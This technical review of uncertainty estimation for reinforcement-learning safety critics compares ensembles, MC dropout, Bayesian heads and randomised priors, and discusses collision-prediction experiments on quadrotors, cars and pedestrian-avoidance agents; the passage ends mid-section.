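# Ensemble, dropout and Bayesian uncertainty estimates for safety critics

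## Safety critics and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated car, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that maps states to actions) to increase the reward. Failures during training are harmless in simulation, but on hardware a fall can break the robot, and a real car could hit a pedestrian. Many researchers therefore train a second function, called a safety critic, alongside the policy. It takes a state and a proposed action and estimates how likely that action is to lead to failure. In this field, a "critic" is a function that scores actions, while the policy chooses them.

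A safety critic learns to estimate danger from a limited set of examples. In a situation unlike its training data, it still returns an estimate, which can be close to zero when the danger is real. The usual remedy is to compute an uncertainty estimate as well, which should be high in exactly those situations. Researchers disagree about how to compute the uncertainty estimate, how to use it and how far to trust it.

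### What a safety critic computes

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, set out a form of the critic that is still in use. Let I(s) equal 1 if state s is a failure (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped the block) and 0 if it is not. The critic for a given policy then satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over any randomness, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. So Q is 1 if the agent has failed, and otherwise it is the discounted Q expected at the next step. A failure ends the episode, so nothing after it counts. If failure is certain but ten steps away and γ is 0.95, then Q is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The output is therefore a discounted probability of failure. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery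 RL* that with γ set to 1 it becomes the plain probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint.

Nobody can observe Q directly, so the algorithm has to compute the training labels. For each recorded step, it evaluates the right-hand side of the equation, using a delayed copy of the critic for the value of the next state. It then moves the critic's output towards the result, which is called a temporal-difference target. Information about a crash can therefore move backwards, one step per update, to the moment when the crash became hard to avoid. A classifier trained on whether each single step is unsafe would miss this, as Srinivasan and colleagues note. However, because the labels consist partly of the critic's own output, an error about one state can enter the labels of all the states that lead to it.

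The estimate is also specific to a particular policy. If the training data include the reckless behaviour of an early, random policy, even a careful action appears dangerous to the critic because reckless actions follow it in the data. Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on a policy that the critic was already constraining.

Some systems use a simpler predictor that estimates the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained one for a quadrotor and a remote-controlled car. Its inputs were the current state, an observation such as a camera image, and a planned sequence of controls. More recently, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained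 a similar predictor for four-legged robots. They label a state 1 if the robot stays up for the next H steps and 0 if it does not, and give less weight to failures further in the future. Because these labels record what happened, the predictor's own mistakes do not affect them. However, the predictor does not account for anything beyond step H. Ju and colleagues found that longer horizons catch more of the failures that develop slowly, but are harder to train and can make the robot too cautious when conditions change.

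### Three uses of the estimate

The most direct use of a safety critic is to block risky actions. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several actions from the policy, discard those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and choose among the rest. If none remain, the agent takes the least risky one. The threshold matters a good deal. In one of their simulated tasks, a short route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer route goes around them. The agent took the longer route when the threshold was 0.05 but crossed the bridge when it was 0.2, even though random noise was disturbing its steps.

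Blocking bad actions does not stop the policy from proposing them. To discourage these proposals, the algorithm can subtract a penalty from the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. The penalty is the estimated risk multiplied by a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Srinivasan and colleagues combined this penalty with blocking.

The remaining option is to hand over control to another policy. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' system, a task policy pursues the reward until the critic's risk estimate for its proposed action exceeds the threshold. A separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce the estimated risk, then acts instead. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, apply the same scheme, with the same critic equation, to a robot arm that plugs in a USB connector. Their recovery policy also takes over when the uncertainty about the risk estimate is high.

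The second trigger addresses inputs that the training data don't cover. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that their method is safe requires several assumptions, including that the training data cover every state and action the agent meets later. They listed inputs that violate this assumption as a subject for future work.

### Known to be safe, or never seen

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) illustrate the gap with a simple experiment. They trained a small network to predict whether an agent moving in a given direction would hit an obstacle, and every obstacle in the training data stood to the agent's right. The predictions were accurate for obstacles on that side. When they put an obstacle on the left, the network sometimes predicted a collision and sometimes predicted none for headings that led straight into it.

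Taken by itself, one of those wrong "no collision" outputs is indistinguishable from the output for a safe heading that appeared a thousand times in training. Training pushes a network's outputs towards the right values at the training examples but doesn't directly constrain them anywhere else, so a low collision prediction may reflect many similar actions that ended well, or it may have no basis in the training data. Kahn and colleagues had already warned that a plain safety predictor "may erroneously conclude that an unsafe environment is safe". In the left-hand experiment, Lütjens and colleagues ran several networks with random parts switched off, and the spread of the predictions did separate the two cases, because it was high in the direction of the new obstacle. This was a toy problem with a single number for the obstacle's position, so it shows that the idea can work, but not that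 it works reliably.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the model was trained, which is not the same as being dangerous. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ground robot that enters a building with walls of a new colour. The images are unfamiliar, but the colour doesn't affect whether the robot will hit anything, and a robot that stopped for it would be useless. An unfamiliar obstacle, however, could cause a collision. A safety critic therefore needs to estimate uncertainty about failure, and the unfamiliarity of the input is only a rough proxy for that.

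### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data or knowledge, so more data could remove it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data is collected. Lütjens and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a pedestrian who may turn left or right. Even after unlimited training, a model will sometimes be unable to predict the turn from the pedestrian's path so far. The uncertainty about the obstacle on the left is epistemic, since a few hundred examples would have removed it.

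The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in a safety critic because its ordinary output is already a probability. An output of 0.3 may reflect thousands of similar training cases, three in ten of which ended in failure. The uncertainty is then due to chance, and 0.3 is correct. But the critic may also output 0.3 for an input that its training data doesn't cover, when the true risk is 0.9. This second kind, epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the probability itself, and a single number cannot express both kinds.

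Three techniques supply the second number.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained to make the same prediction. They are often trained by bootstrapping, in which each network gets its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. The spread of their outputs on a single input, called their disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one network. It runs that network many times on the same input, randomly switching off a different set of units each time. The spread of the outputs across these runs replaces the spread across an ensemble's members.

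A Bayesian head is an output layer, added to an otherwise ordinary network, that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Each plausible setting of the weights gives a different prediction, and uncertainty is high where those predictions differ widely.

An ensemble's measured disagreement depends on whether it is computed on logits or on probabilities. A logit is the unbounded number that a network computes first and then squashes into a probability between 0 and 1. Kahn and colleagues measure disagreement on the logits, because squashing shrinks differences near 0 and 1. For example, an ensemble of three might give an action logits of −9, −6 and −3. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.05, so on that scale the spread seems small and the action seems safe. The logits have a standard deviation of about 2.4. The cautious estimate of Kahn and colleagues adds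 the standard deviation to the mean logit before squashing, which here raises the estimated risk from 0.25% to just under 3%. Adding it twice gives 25%. The engineer chooses how many times to add it.

### Measuring a warning

An alarm can fail by missing a dangerous case or by going off in a harmless one. Its true positive rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it goes off, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A safety filter, which lets a proposed action through or replaces it with a safer one, involves a similar tradeoff. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe how a strict limit on uncertainty rejects familiar situations and makes the robot too conservative, while a loose limit lets unfamiliar ones pass.

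The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare danger is, which can make a detector look better than it is. If 10 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, an alarm with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% goes off about 58 times, and about 49 of those alarms are false.

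A critic is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed ones, so that one in ten of the actions it assigns a 10% risk ends in failure. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed probabilities. A detector can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. In Shithil and Liu's USB experiments, with distracting objects and rearranged cables in view, the uncertainty score of an ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89 but a calibration error of 0.30. MC dropout had an AUROC of only 0.62, with a calibration error of 0.13.

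In the same experiments, the ensemble flagged 82% of the unsafe runs in familiar conditions but only 43% in altered ones. Its false positive rate also fell, from 25% to 15%, so it became less likely to raise an alarm when there was more to flag. These results come from one task on one robot, in a paper that used the ensemble as a comparison for the method it proposes, a single network that outputs its own uncertainty. That network had an AUROC of 0.94 in the altered conditions but flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs there.

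Such results also depend on what counts as a positive. Some experiments score an alarm on whether it detects failures, others on whether it detects OOD inputs. The robot among the repainted walls would gain a point for stopping under OOD scoring but lose one under failure scoring.

### Four views of what to do with uncertainty

Kahn et al. and Lütjens et al. use the oldest approach discussed here, which treats disagreement between networks as a warning. Networks trained on overlapping data should agree where the data are plentiful and differ where they are thin, so the robot slows down or keeps its distance when their collision predictions diverge.

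Other methods estimate **uncertainty in the dynamics model**, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If that prediction is unreliable, so is any estimate of risk built on it. Seo and colleagues count a transition as a failure when the ensemble's uncertainty about it is too high, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats leaving the well-modelled region as a failure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent's plan to satisfy the safety constraints under every model in a sampled set.

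**Pessimism in the critic** raises an action's estimated risk in proportion to the uncertainty about it, so the ordinary risk threshold can be used without a separate alarm. Ju and colleagues do this by giving most weight to the ensemble members that predict the highest risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) achieves a similar effect without measuring uncertainty. Its training objective makes the critic overestimate the risk of failure for actions that the policy favours but the data do not contain.

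Supporters of **distance-aware Bayesian models** doubt that any of this spread is reliable far from the data. They want an output layer designed so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. A Bayesian model does not necessarily have this property. In 2018, McAllister and colleagues observed that the approximate Bayesian networks then in use were still overconfident on OOD inputs. An early collision predictor in *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did better. Its variance rose on novel obstacles, while the comparison model's did not.

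These views differ on four points. The first is whether the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes, since networks that share an architecture and most of their data may agree on a wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to detect. The second is whether uncertainty rises away from the training data. Using uncertainty as an alarm assumes that it does, and distance-aware models are designed to make it do so. The third is whether ignorance can be separated from chance in practice. Seo and colleagues hold that the usual measure, the variance of an ensemble's predictions, mixes the two, so a filter based on it may miss real hazards or intervene because of harmless noise. A pessimist can accept some mixing, though it reduces task performance. The fourth is whether a warning prevents harm, since even a correct alarm protects no one if it comes when no safe action is left.

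## The case for disagreement as a sign of missing data

A neural network usually has more adjustable weights than its training data can determine, so many settings fit the data about equally well. Training from a random starting point arrives at one of them. If an engineer trains five critics from five starting points, all five should give roughly the same risk for situations that the data cover well, because training corrects any critic that doesn't fit the data. In other situations, each critic's output depends on how it extends the pattern it has fitted, so the five can differ. Disagreement among them therefore indicates that the data do not determine the risk in that situation.

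Disagreement among the critics can signal missing data even if none of them is right about an unfamiliar situation or detects that it is unfamiliar. Not having to detect unfamiliarity is the main advantage over training one network to output its own error bar. As Kahn and colleagues point out, such a network learns its error bars from the training data too. It can learn how noisy the outcomes are in that data, but nothing in its training guarantees a large error bar on an unfamiliar input.

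### Five critics in two states

Suppose five critics estimate the risk of the same action in two states. The first state resembles thousands of training examples and the second resembles none.

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of the five critics | −3.1, −2.9, −3.0, −3.2, −2.8 | −6, −1, −4, 1, −5 |
| Mean logit | −3 | −3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| Individual risk estimates | 3.9% to 5.7% | 0.2% to 73% |
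| Risk at the mean logit | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Risk at the mean plus one standard deviation | 5.5% | 48% |

A safety filter that blocks actions above 10% risk allows the action in both states if it uses only the mean logit. If it first adds one standard deviation to the mean, it still allows the action in the familiar state but blocks it in the unfamiliar one.

Five critics are a small sample, however. Without the fourth critic, the mean logit in the unfamiliar state would be −4 with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the cautious estimate would fall from 48% to 14%. Kahn and colleagues warn that ensembles small enough to run on a robot often give inaccurate uncertainty estimates for this reason.

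### Bootstrapped ensembles

The classic way to obtain such a set of critics has four steps:

1. From a dataset of N examples, draw N examples at random with replacement. Repeat this once for each critic.
2. Give each critic its own random initial weights.
3. Train each critic on its own resampled dataset.
4. Run all the critics on a new input, and take the mean and standard deviation of their logits.

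Each resample repeats some examples and omits others. The chance that it contains a particular example is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% when N is large. If the data include only one crash of a certain kind, the chance that all five critics train on it is about 10%, and the chance that none does is under 1%. In roughly nine cases out of ten, some critics train on the crash and others do not, so they are likely to disagree about similar situations. If the data include 50 such crashes, each critic trains on about 32 of them, and the omissions matter much less.

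The method also has theoretical support. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability distribution over a model's weights after updating a prior distribution on the data. The spread of predictions across the posterior is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it is too hard to compute exactly for a large network. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) got almost the same epistemic uncertainty from 100 posterior samples of a simple yes/no model as from 100 copies of the model fitted to bootstrapped datasets. They also prove that the bootstrap estimate converges to the Bayesian one as the data grow, assuming that some setting of the model's weights matches reality exactly and that the data can identify it. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that the result is weaker when data are scarce.

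Disagreement is harder to preserve when critics learn from temporal-difference targets. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, brought bootstrapping to deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use such targets to estimate the future reward of each action. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why each ensemble member should build its targets from its own predictions. If a state always leads to the unfamiliar state in the table, the critics should be about as uncertain about the earlier state as about the later one. If they all train towards one shared target, they converge on the same value for the earlier state and no longer disagree. With separate targets, the critic that gives the later state a 73% risk also gives the earlier state a high risk, so the disagreement carries over to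 the earlier state.

### Deep ensembles

Resampling leaves each network with only 63% of the distinct examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) omits resampling, which made the results worse in its experiments. Every member of its deep ensemble trains on the full dataset, and the members differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training can leave a neural network in any of many local optima, so different starting points produce different networks. The method would achieve nothing for a model with a single best fit, because every member would arrive at it.

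The members train on a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, such as the usual loss for classifiers. The ensemble then averages the members' probabilities. In the unfamiliar state above, the average probability is 21%, against 4.7% at the mean logit, so the average responds to disagreement even without a separate measure of spread. An optional step makes the predictions smoother by adding training inputs that have been slightly altered to increase the loss.

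Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so a good model should spread its probability over all ten digits. The ensemble's predictions on letters became less certain as they added networks, much faster than MC dropout's did as they added samples. MC dropout still assigned some letters to a digit with high confidence. They found the same pattern when they trained on SVHN, a standard dataset of digit images, and tested on pictures of objects. However, they measured the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which also rises when each network is unsure by itself, so the experiment does not isolate disagreement.

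Jain and Bates later measured where the disagreement comes from. They used four classification tasks, two with everyday images, one with skin lesions and one with news articles. For each task, they trained a deep ensemble on each of several bootstrapped datasets, which let them separate the uncertainty due to resampling from the uncertainty due to random training choices. Resampling contributed only 0.21 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as training choices did. An ordinary deep ensemble captured 83% to 94% of the uncertainty due to training choices and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order.

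This supports leaving out the resampling, but it complicates the idea that disagreement measures missing data, because a random starting point is not evidence about the world. Supporters can reply that starting points only matter where the data do not determine the predictions. But Jain and Bates themselves suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than extra data would. If so, part of the disagreement comes from the training procedure, and a robot could not remove that part by gathering experience.

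### MC dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed MC dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Engineers already used ordinary dropout to stop networks from overfitting, or fitting the quirks of the training examples. At each training step, the algorithm switches off a random set of units and adjusts the weights of the rest. Normally, all the units are on when the network is in use. MC dropout keeps switching units off at random during use, and takes the mean and variance of the outputs from T runs on the same input.

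Each random selection of units is in effect a smaller network, and training pushes each one to fit the data. So the argument for ensembles applies here too, although networks that share weights can't differ as much as networks trained separately. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find this ensemble interpretation of dropout more plausible than Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian one.

The Bayesian interpretation of dropout starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. A deep Gaussian process chains several of these together, like the layers of a network. Its exact posterior is intractable, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. In that family, each group of weights attached to a unit takes its learned values with probability p and is zero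 otherwise, as in dropout. They show that finding the closest match has the same training objective as dropout with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network trained this way therefore already contains the approximation, and each run with dropout on is a sample from it.

For a network that predicts a number, the resulting variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (average of the squared outputs − square of the average output)

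with τ = p·l² / (2Nλ). Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and l is a length-scale that expresses a prior assumption about how quickly the function varies. The term 1/τ represents noise and is the same for every input. Only the part in brackets, the spread of the T outputs, can flag an unfamiliar one.

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights, a Gaussian prior on those weights, and weight decay that matches the prior. But their digit experiment used dropout only before the last layer, as was usual for image networks. Even the closest match in a simple family of distributions can be far from the true posterior. Osband and colleagues also object that the spread from dropout does not have to shrink as data accumulate.

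In the digit experiment, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of a 1 in steps and ran the network 100 times on each version. It classified two of the middle versions as a 5. Its probability for 5 on these images could be close to 1, but across the 100 runs, the ranges of the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, overlapped for several digits, which showed that the answer was unreliable.

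### Randomised prior functions

Bootstrapping can fail completely when the data are too uniform. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every resample of its data contains only zeros, so every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. If the training data for a safety critic contain no failures, all five critics could likewise predict that nothing is dangerous.

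One way to make ensemble members disagree where data is missing is to give each member a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights never change. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one, and training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. The members therefore agree at the training examples. Away from those examples, nothing makes the trainable networks compensate for the different fixed ones, so the predictions differ.

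In one special case, the members are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the model is linear, so its prediction for an input x is xᵀθ, where θ is the list of weights. The observed targets y contain Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the prior for θ is Gaussian with mean θ₀ and variance λ for each weight (λ no longer stands for weight decay). Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and let A = XᵀX/σ² + I/λ, where I is the identity matrix. The standard result for the posterior is

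mean = A⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + θ₀/λ), covariance = A⁻¹

To create one member, add fresh noise with variance σ² to every target, which gives ỹ, and draw random weights θ̃ from the prior. Then find the θ that minimizes

Σ(ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + (σ²/λ)·‖θ − θ̃‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = A⁻¹(Xᵀỹ/σ² + θ̃/λ). This is a linear function of Gaussian quantities, so θ is Gaussian. On average, ỹ equals y and θ̃ equals θ₀, so the mean of θ is the posterior mean. The noise in the targets contributes XᵀX/σ² to the covariance of the bracketed term, and the random prior weights contribute I/λ. These sum to A, so the covariance of θ is A⁻¹·A·A⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. If we write θ as θ̃ + w, then θ̃ gives the weights of the fixed network and w gives those of the trainable one, which the algorithm trains with a penalty on the size of w.

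A small case with σ² = λ = 1, θ₀ = 0 and two input features shows why both sources of randomness are necessary. The first feature equals 1 in all four training examples. The second indicates ice on the floor and equals 0 in all of them. The posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2 for the first weight and 1 for the second, because the data contain no information about ice. The variance across the randomised members matches both values. If the engineer keeps the noisy targets but replaces the random prior weights with zeros, the first variance falls only slightly, to 4/25 = 0.16, but the second falls to zero. The ice weight is then exactly 0 in every member, so the ensemble shows no disagreement about ice even though no member was trained on an example with ice.

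The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Osband and colleagues present it as a sanity check. In 2018 they tested the method on exploration, where an agent seeks out states on which the ensemble members disagree. In one task, only one of 2^N action sequences earns a reward, and the others earn nothing or incur a small penalty. Ensembles of 20 networks with prior functions succeeded up to the largest size tested, N = 60, while ensembles without them failed on the larger versions. On a task in which the agent has to swing up a pole and balance it, only the version with prior functions ever earned a positive total. These results matter for safety critics because success depended on disagreement about states the agent had not visited. They do not show that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the danger, and the engineer sets the scale of the prior functions. *Bayesian Neural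 Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) is an example of continuing research on similar methods.

### What the argument assumes

If ample data make well-trained networks agree, then disagreement is good evidence that data are missing. A safety filter also relies on the converse, that agreement means the data were there, but the argument supports this less well, because networks may agree even where data are missing. Prior functions make a shared mistake less likely but can't exclude it. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022), which applies both dropout and ensembles to a Q-network, notes that neither method guarantees meaningful uncertainty on extreme inputs when the number of samples is finite.

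The significance of a given spread also depends on the level of risk. Jain and Bates show that for a yes/no outcome with true probability p, epistemic uncertainty is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). A spread of one percentage point indicates about 25 times as much epistemic uncertainty when the risk is 1% as when it is 50%. This supports the use of logits, which also magnify differences near 0 and 1, but logits can exaggerate these differences. Subtracting 6 from each logit in the unfamiliar state leaves the standard deviation at 2.9, although all five critics now predict a risk below 1%. An alarm triggered by the standard deviation alone would go off even though the cautious estimate would be only 0.2%.

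Finally, the critic's inputs have to reflect the novelty. If the model in the ice example had no feature for ice, an icy floor and a dry one would produce identical inputs, and no method based on disagreement could tell them apart. Partial resemblance to the training data can have a similar effect. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested an ensemble of digit-classifying networks on letters, and the networks disagreed least on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

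### What each method costs

| Method | Networks to train | Network runs per input | Numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | K | K | 50 in simulation, 5 on robots (Kahn and colleagues) |
| Deep ensemble | K | K | 5 by default (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues) |
| MC dropout | 1 | T | 10 can be enough, 1,000 for smooth plots (Gal and Ghahramani) |
| Randomised priors | K, plus K fixed networks | 2K | 20 (Osband and colleagues) |

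The K members of an ensemble can train and run in parallel, so with enough hardware an ensemble takes little more time than one network, but it needs K times the memory. MC dropout needs no extra memory for weights, and its forward passes can also run in parallel.

A design that needs less computation shares most of the network. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes bootstrapped DQN as one network with K output heads. Each head has its own target network, and a list of zeros and ones attached to every recorded step determines which heads train on that step. Osband and colleagues likewise shared the image-processing layers in their largest experiment to save computation. Sharing limits how much the heads can differ, because heads that receive the same internal features cannot disagree about a detail those features omit.

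Computing time matters most on a robot, which has to evaluate many candidate actions before each move. Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor compares 190 candidate manoeuvres at every step, so five networks require 950 evaluations and 50 require 9,500, before counting any dropout samples. The team used only five networks on the real vehicles because they needed predictions in real time.

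## Collision prediction on robots and vehicles

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles has to hit some first, because its collision predictor needs examples of collisions. In 2017, Kahn and colleagues tried to keep these early collisions slow by making their robots move gently where the networks' risk predictions differ and speed up where they agree. Later work on pedestrians and traffic reused much of this design and found a kind of danger that it does not detect.

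### Disagreement as a speed limit

At each step, the robot compares a fixed set of short manoeuvres, begins the one with the lowest cost and then compares them all again. The cost of a manoeuvre is

task cost + c · v² · L(m + λ·s)

Here v is the robot's speed, and c sets the weight of collisions relative to the task. The networks, each run with dropout, produce a set of logits with mean m and standard deviation s. The logistic function L(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a logit into a probability, and λ is the number of standard deviations added.

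Suppose m is −3 and s is 2. The estimated risk is L(−3), or 5%, with λ = 0, and it rises to 27% with λ = 1 and 73% with λ = 2. Because Kahn and colleagues take the spread on the logits, adding λs multiplies the odds of a collision by e^(λs), which is about 7.4 for λ = 1, whatever the starting risk. Disagreement therefore has little effect when the starting risk is very low. If m is −9 and s is still 2, raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the estimate only from 0.01% to 0.09%, and the robot hardly slows down.

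Because the collision penalty grows with the square of speed, doubling the speed quadruples it. Suppose the task penalty is the squared difference between v and a target of 1.6 m/s, the collision weight c is 10, and the risk P does not depend on speed. The total penalty is then lowest at a speed of 1.6/(1 + 10P). The robot travels at about 1.1 m/s when the risk is 0.05 and about 0.4 m/s when it is 0.27. The robot needs no separate safety controller, but the design assumes that a slower robot is safer.

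### The constant-penalty control

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a single cylinder, using a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. The ensemble had 50 small networks with a dropout rate of 20%. The team repeated each experiment of 20 rounds of 20 flights with five random seeds. With λ = 0, the quadrotor approached the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Higher values of λ reduced crash speeds but also slowed learning, and at the highest values the quadrotor never reached full speed.

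Kahn and colleagues tested whether the safer training could be explained without uncertainty, since anything that raises the estimated risk slows the robot and makes its crashes gentler. They replaced the term λs with a constant, the same for every image and manoeuvre. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the flying worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the quadrotor then performed its task badly. Raising the collision weight c while ignoring uncertainty did not reduce crashes.

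So the benefit depended on where the robot was cautious, and general slowness does not explain it. This is the paper's most informative result, because a comparison with an ordinary robot alone could not have shown it. But a constant is a weak baseline. A signal that varied with the image for another reason, such as one that grew whenever a large shape filled the frame, might have worked as well as disagreement. Kahn and colleagues also ran the control only in simulation, with 50 networks, whereas the real vehicles used five.

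### Results on real vehicles

The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. Training started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. To protect the hardware, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. Over five repetitions, the version with λ = 2 had substantially fewer collisions than the version with λ = 0, especially at high speed. But it took longer to approach the target speed, and its final performance was worse. Kahn and colleagues suggest this may be because the planner settled on a poor strategy, since nothing encouraged it to explore, or because the uncertainty estimates were too high.

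The remote-controlled car had no such protection and could hit obstacles at its full 1.2 m/s. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0, and drove about as well. But each setting had only two runs, each with roughly 15 minutes of driving, so the difference could easily be luck. By the end of training, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision.

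In all these experiments, the robot kept training in the place where the team measured its crashes. Its uncertainty was high at first because it had little data, and fell as it collected more. In 2018, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues addressed the harder problem of a trained robot entering a different building. They argue that even a perfect Bayesian treatment of the weights would not be enough, because a network trained on one kind of image has no sound basis for processing another kind.

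To address this, they use a generative model trained only on familiar images. The model compresses the new image into a short code, then produces several familiar-looking images that could correspond to it. The collision predictor evaluates each one. Its predictions should agree when walls have been repainted but differ when there is an unfamiliar obstacle, which raises the uncertainty.

McAllister and colleagues tested this in simulation and on data from a real remote-controlled car. It helped four existing prediction methods avoid a larger share of impending crashes for a given amount of autonomous driving. However, the compression step has to work on images unlike any in its training data, and the team concedes that it could behave unpredictably on them.

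### Steering around the unfamiliar

Lütjens and colleagues extended the approach to moving obstacles in 2018. In their simulation, an agent crosses the path of one pedestrian. It uses five LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps. The networks receive the recent positions and velocities of the pedestrian, together with the agent's own actions. The agent chooses among 11 motion primitives, short manoeuvres that each have a fixed heading. It runs each network 20 times with dropout, which gives 100 predictions for every manoeuvre, and it takes the manoeuvre that minimises

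200 · variance + 25 · mean collision probability + 2 · time to goal

Unlike Kahn and colleagues, they do not multiply the uncertainty by the speed, since stopping can be dangerous, for example on a highway. Their agent steers away from the uncertain area instead. They also compute the variance from the predicted probabilities, so the agent can prefer a certain crash to a possible one. If all 100 predictions for a manoeuvre give a collision probability of 1, the variance is 0 and the two risk terms add up to 25. If half give 1 and half give 0, the variance is 0.25 and the terms add up to 62.5. With only these two options and equal times to the goal, the agent would choose the certain crash. Kahn and colleagues' formula avoids this because its risk estimate can't exceed 1.

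The weight of 200 applies only at the end of training. It starts at −50,000, which rewards uncertain manoeuvres and makes the agent explore. In one difficult case, an agent with a constant weight never learned to go around an obstacle and collided in 80% of its runs, while the changing weight led to a better policy. Changing the weight addresses one of the reasons Kahn and colleagues gave for their quadrotor's poor final performance.

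During training, the pedestrian followed a cooperative rule called RVO (reciprocal velocity obstacles), under which both parties adjust their paths to avoid each other. Lütjens and colleagues then corrupted the agent's observations in four ways not used in training. The table gives the variance summed over the 11 manoeuvres. The third column converts this sum into a typical standard deviation for one manoeuvre, which can't exceed 0.5. The last column compares the agent with one trained the same way but without the variance penalty.

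| Observations | Summed variance | Typical spread per manoeuvre | Collisions against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.18 | Similar |
| Noise added | 0.820 | 0.27 | Fewer |
| 20% dropped at random | 1.93 | 0.42 | Similar |
| Velocity masked | 1.37 | 0.35 | Fewer |
| Position masked | 2.41 | 0.47 | Fewer |

The increases are large compared with the variation between training runs, whose standard deviation was at most 0.134. With the position masked, the spread is close to that of 50 confident predictions of a collision and 50 of safety.

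Higher uncertainty did not always come with a larger reduction in collisions, though. Uncertainty was second highest when observations were dropped, but the agent had no fewer collisions than the baseline, which took longer to reach the goal. One possible reason is that the penalty affects the agent's choice only if it differs between manoeuvres. If the variance is equally high in every direction, all 11 headings get the same penalty. The summed variance does not distinguish that case from high variance towards the pedestrian alone.

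### The pedestrians that raised no alarm

Lütjens and colleagues also tested the agent on uncooperative pedestrians, the danger that motivated the paper. The uncertainty did not rise significantly, and they offer two explanations in their discussion.

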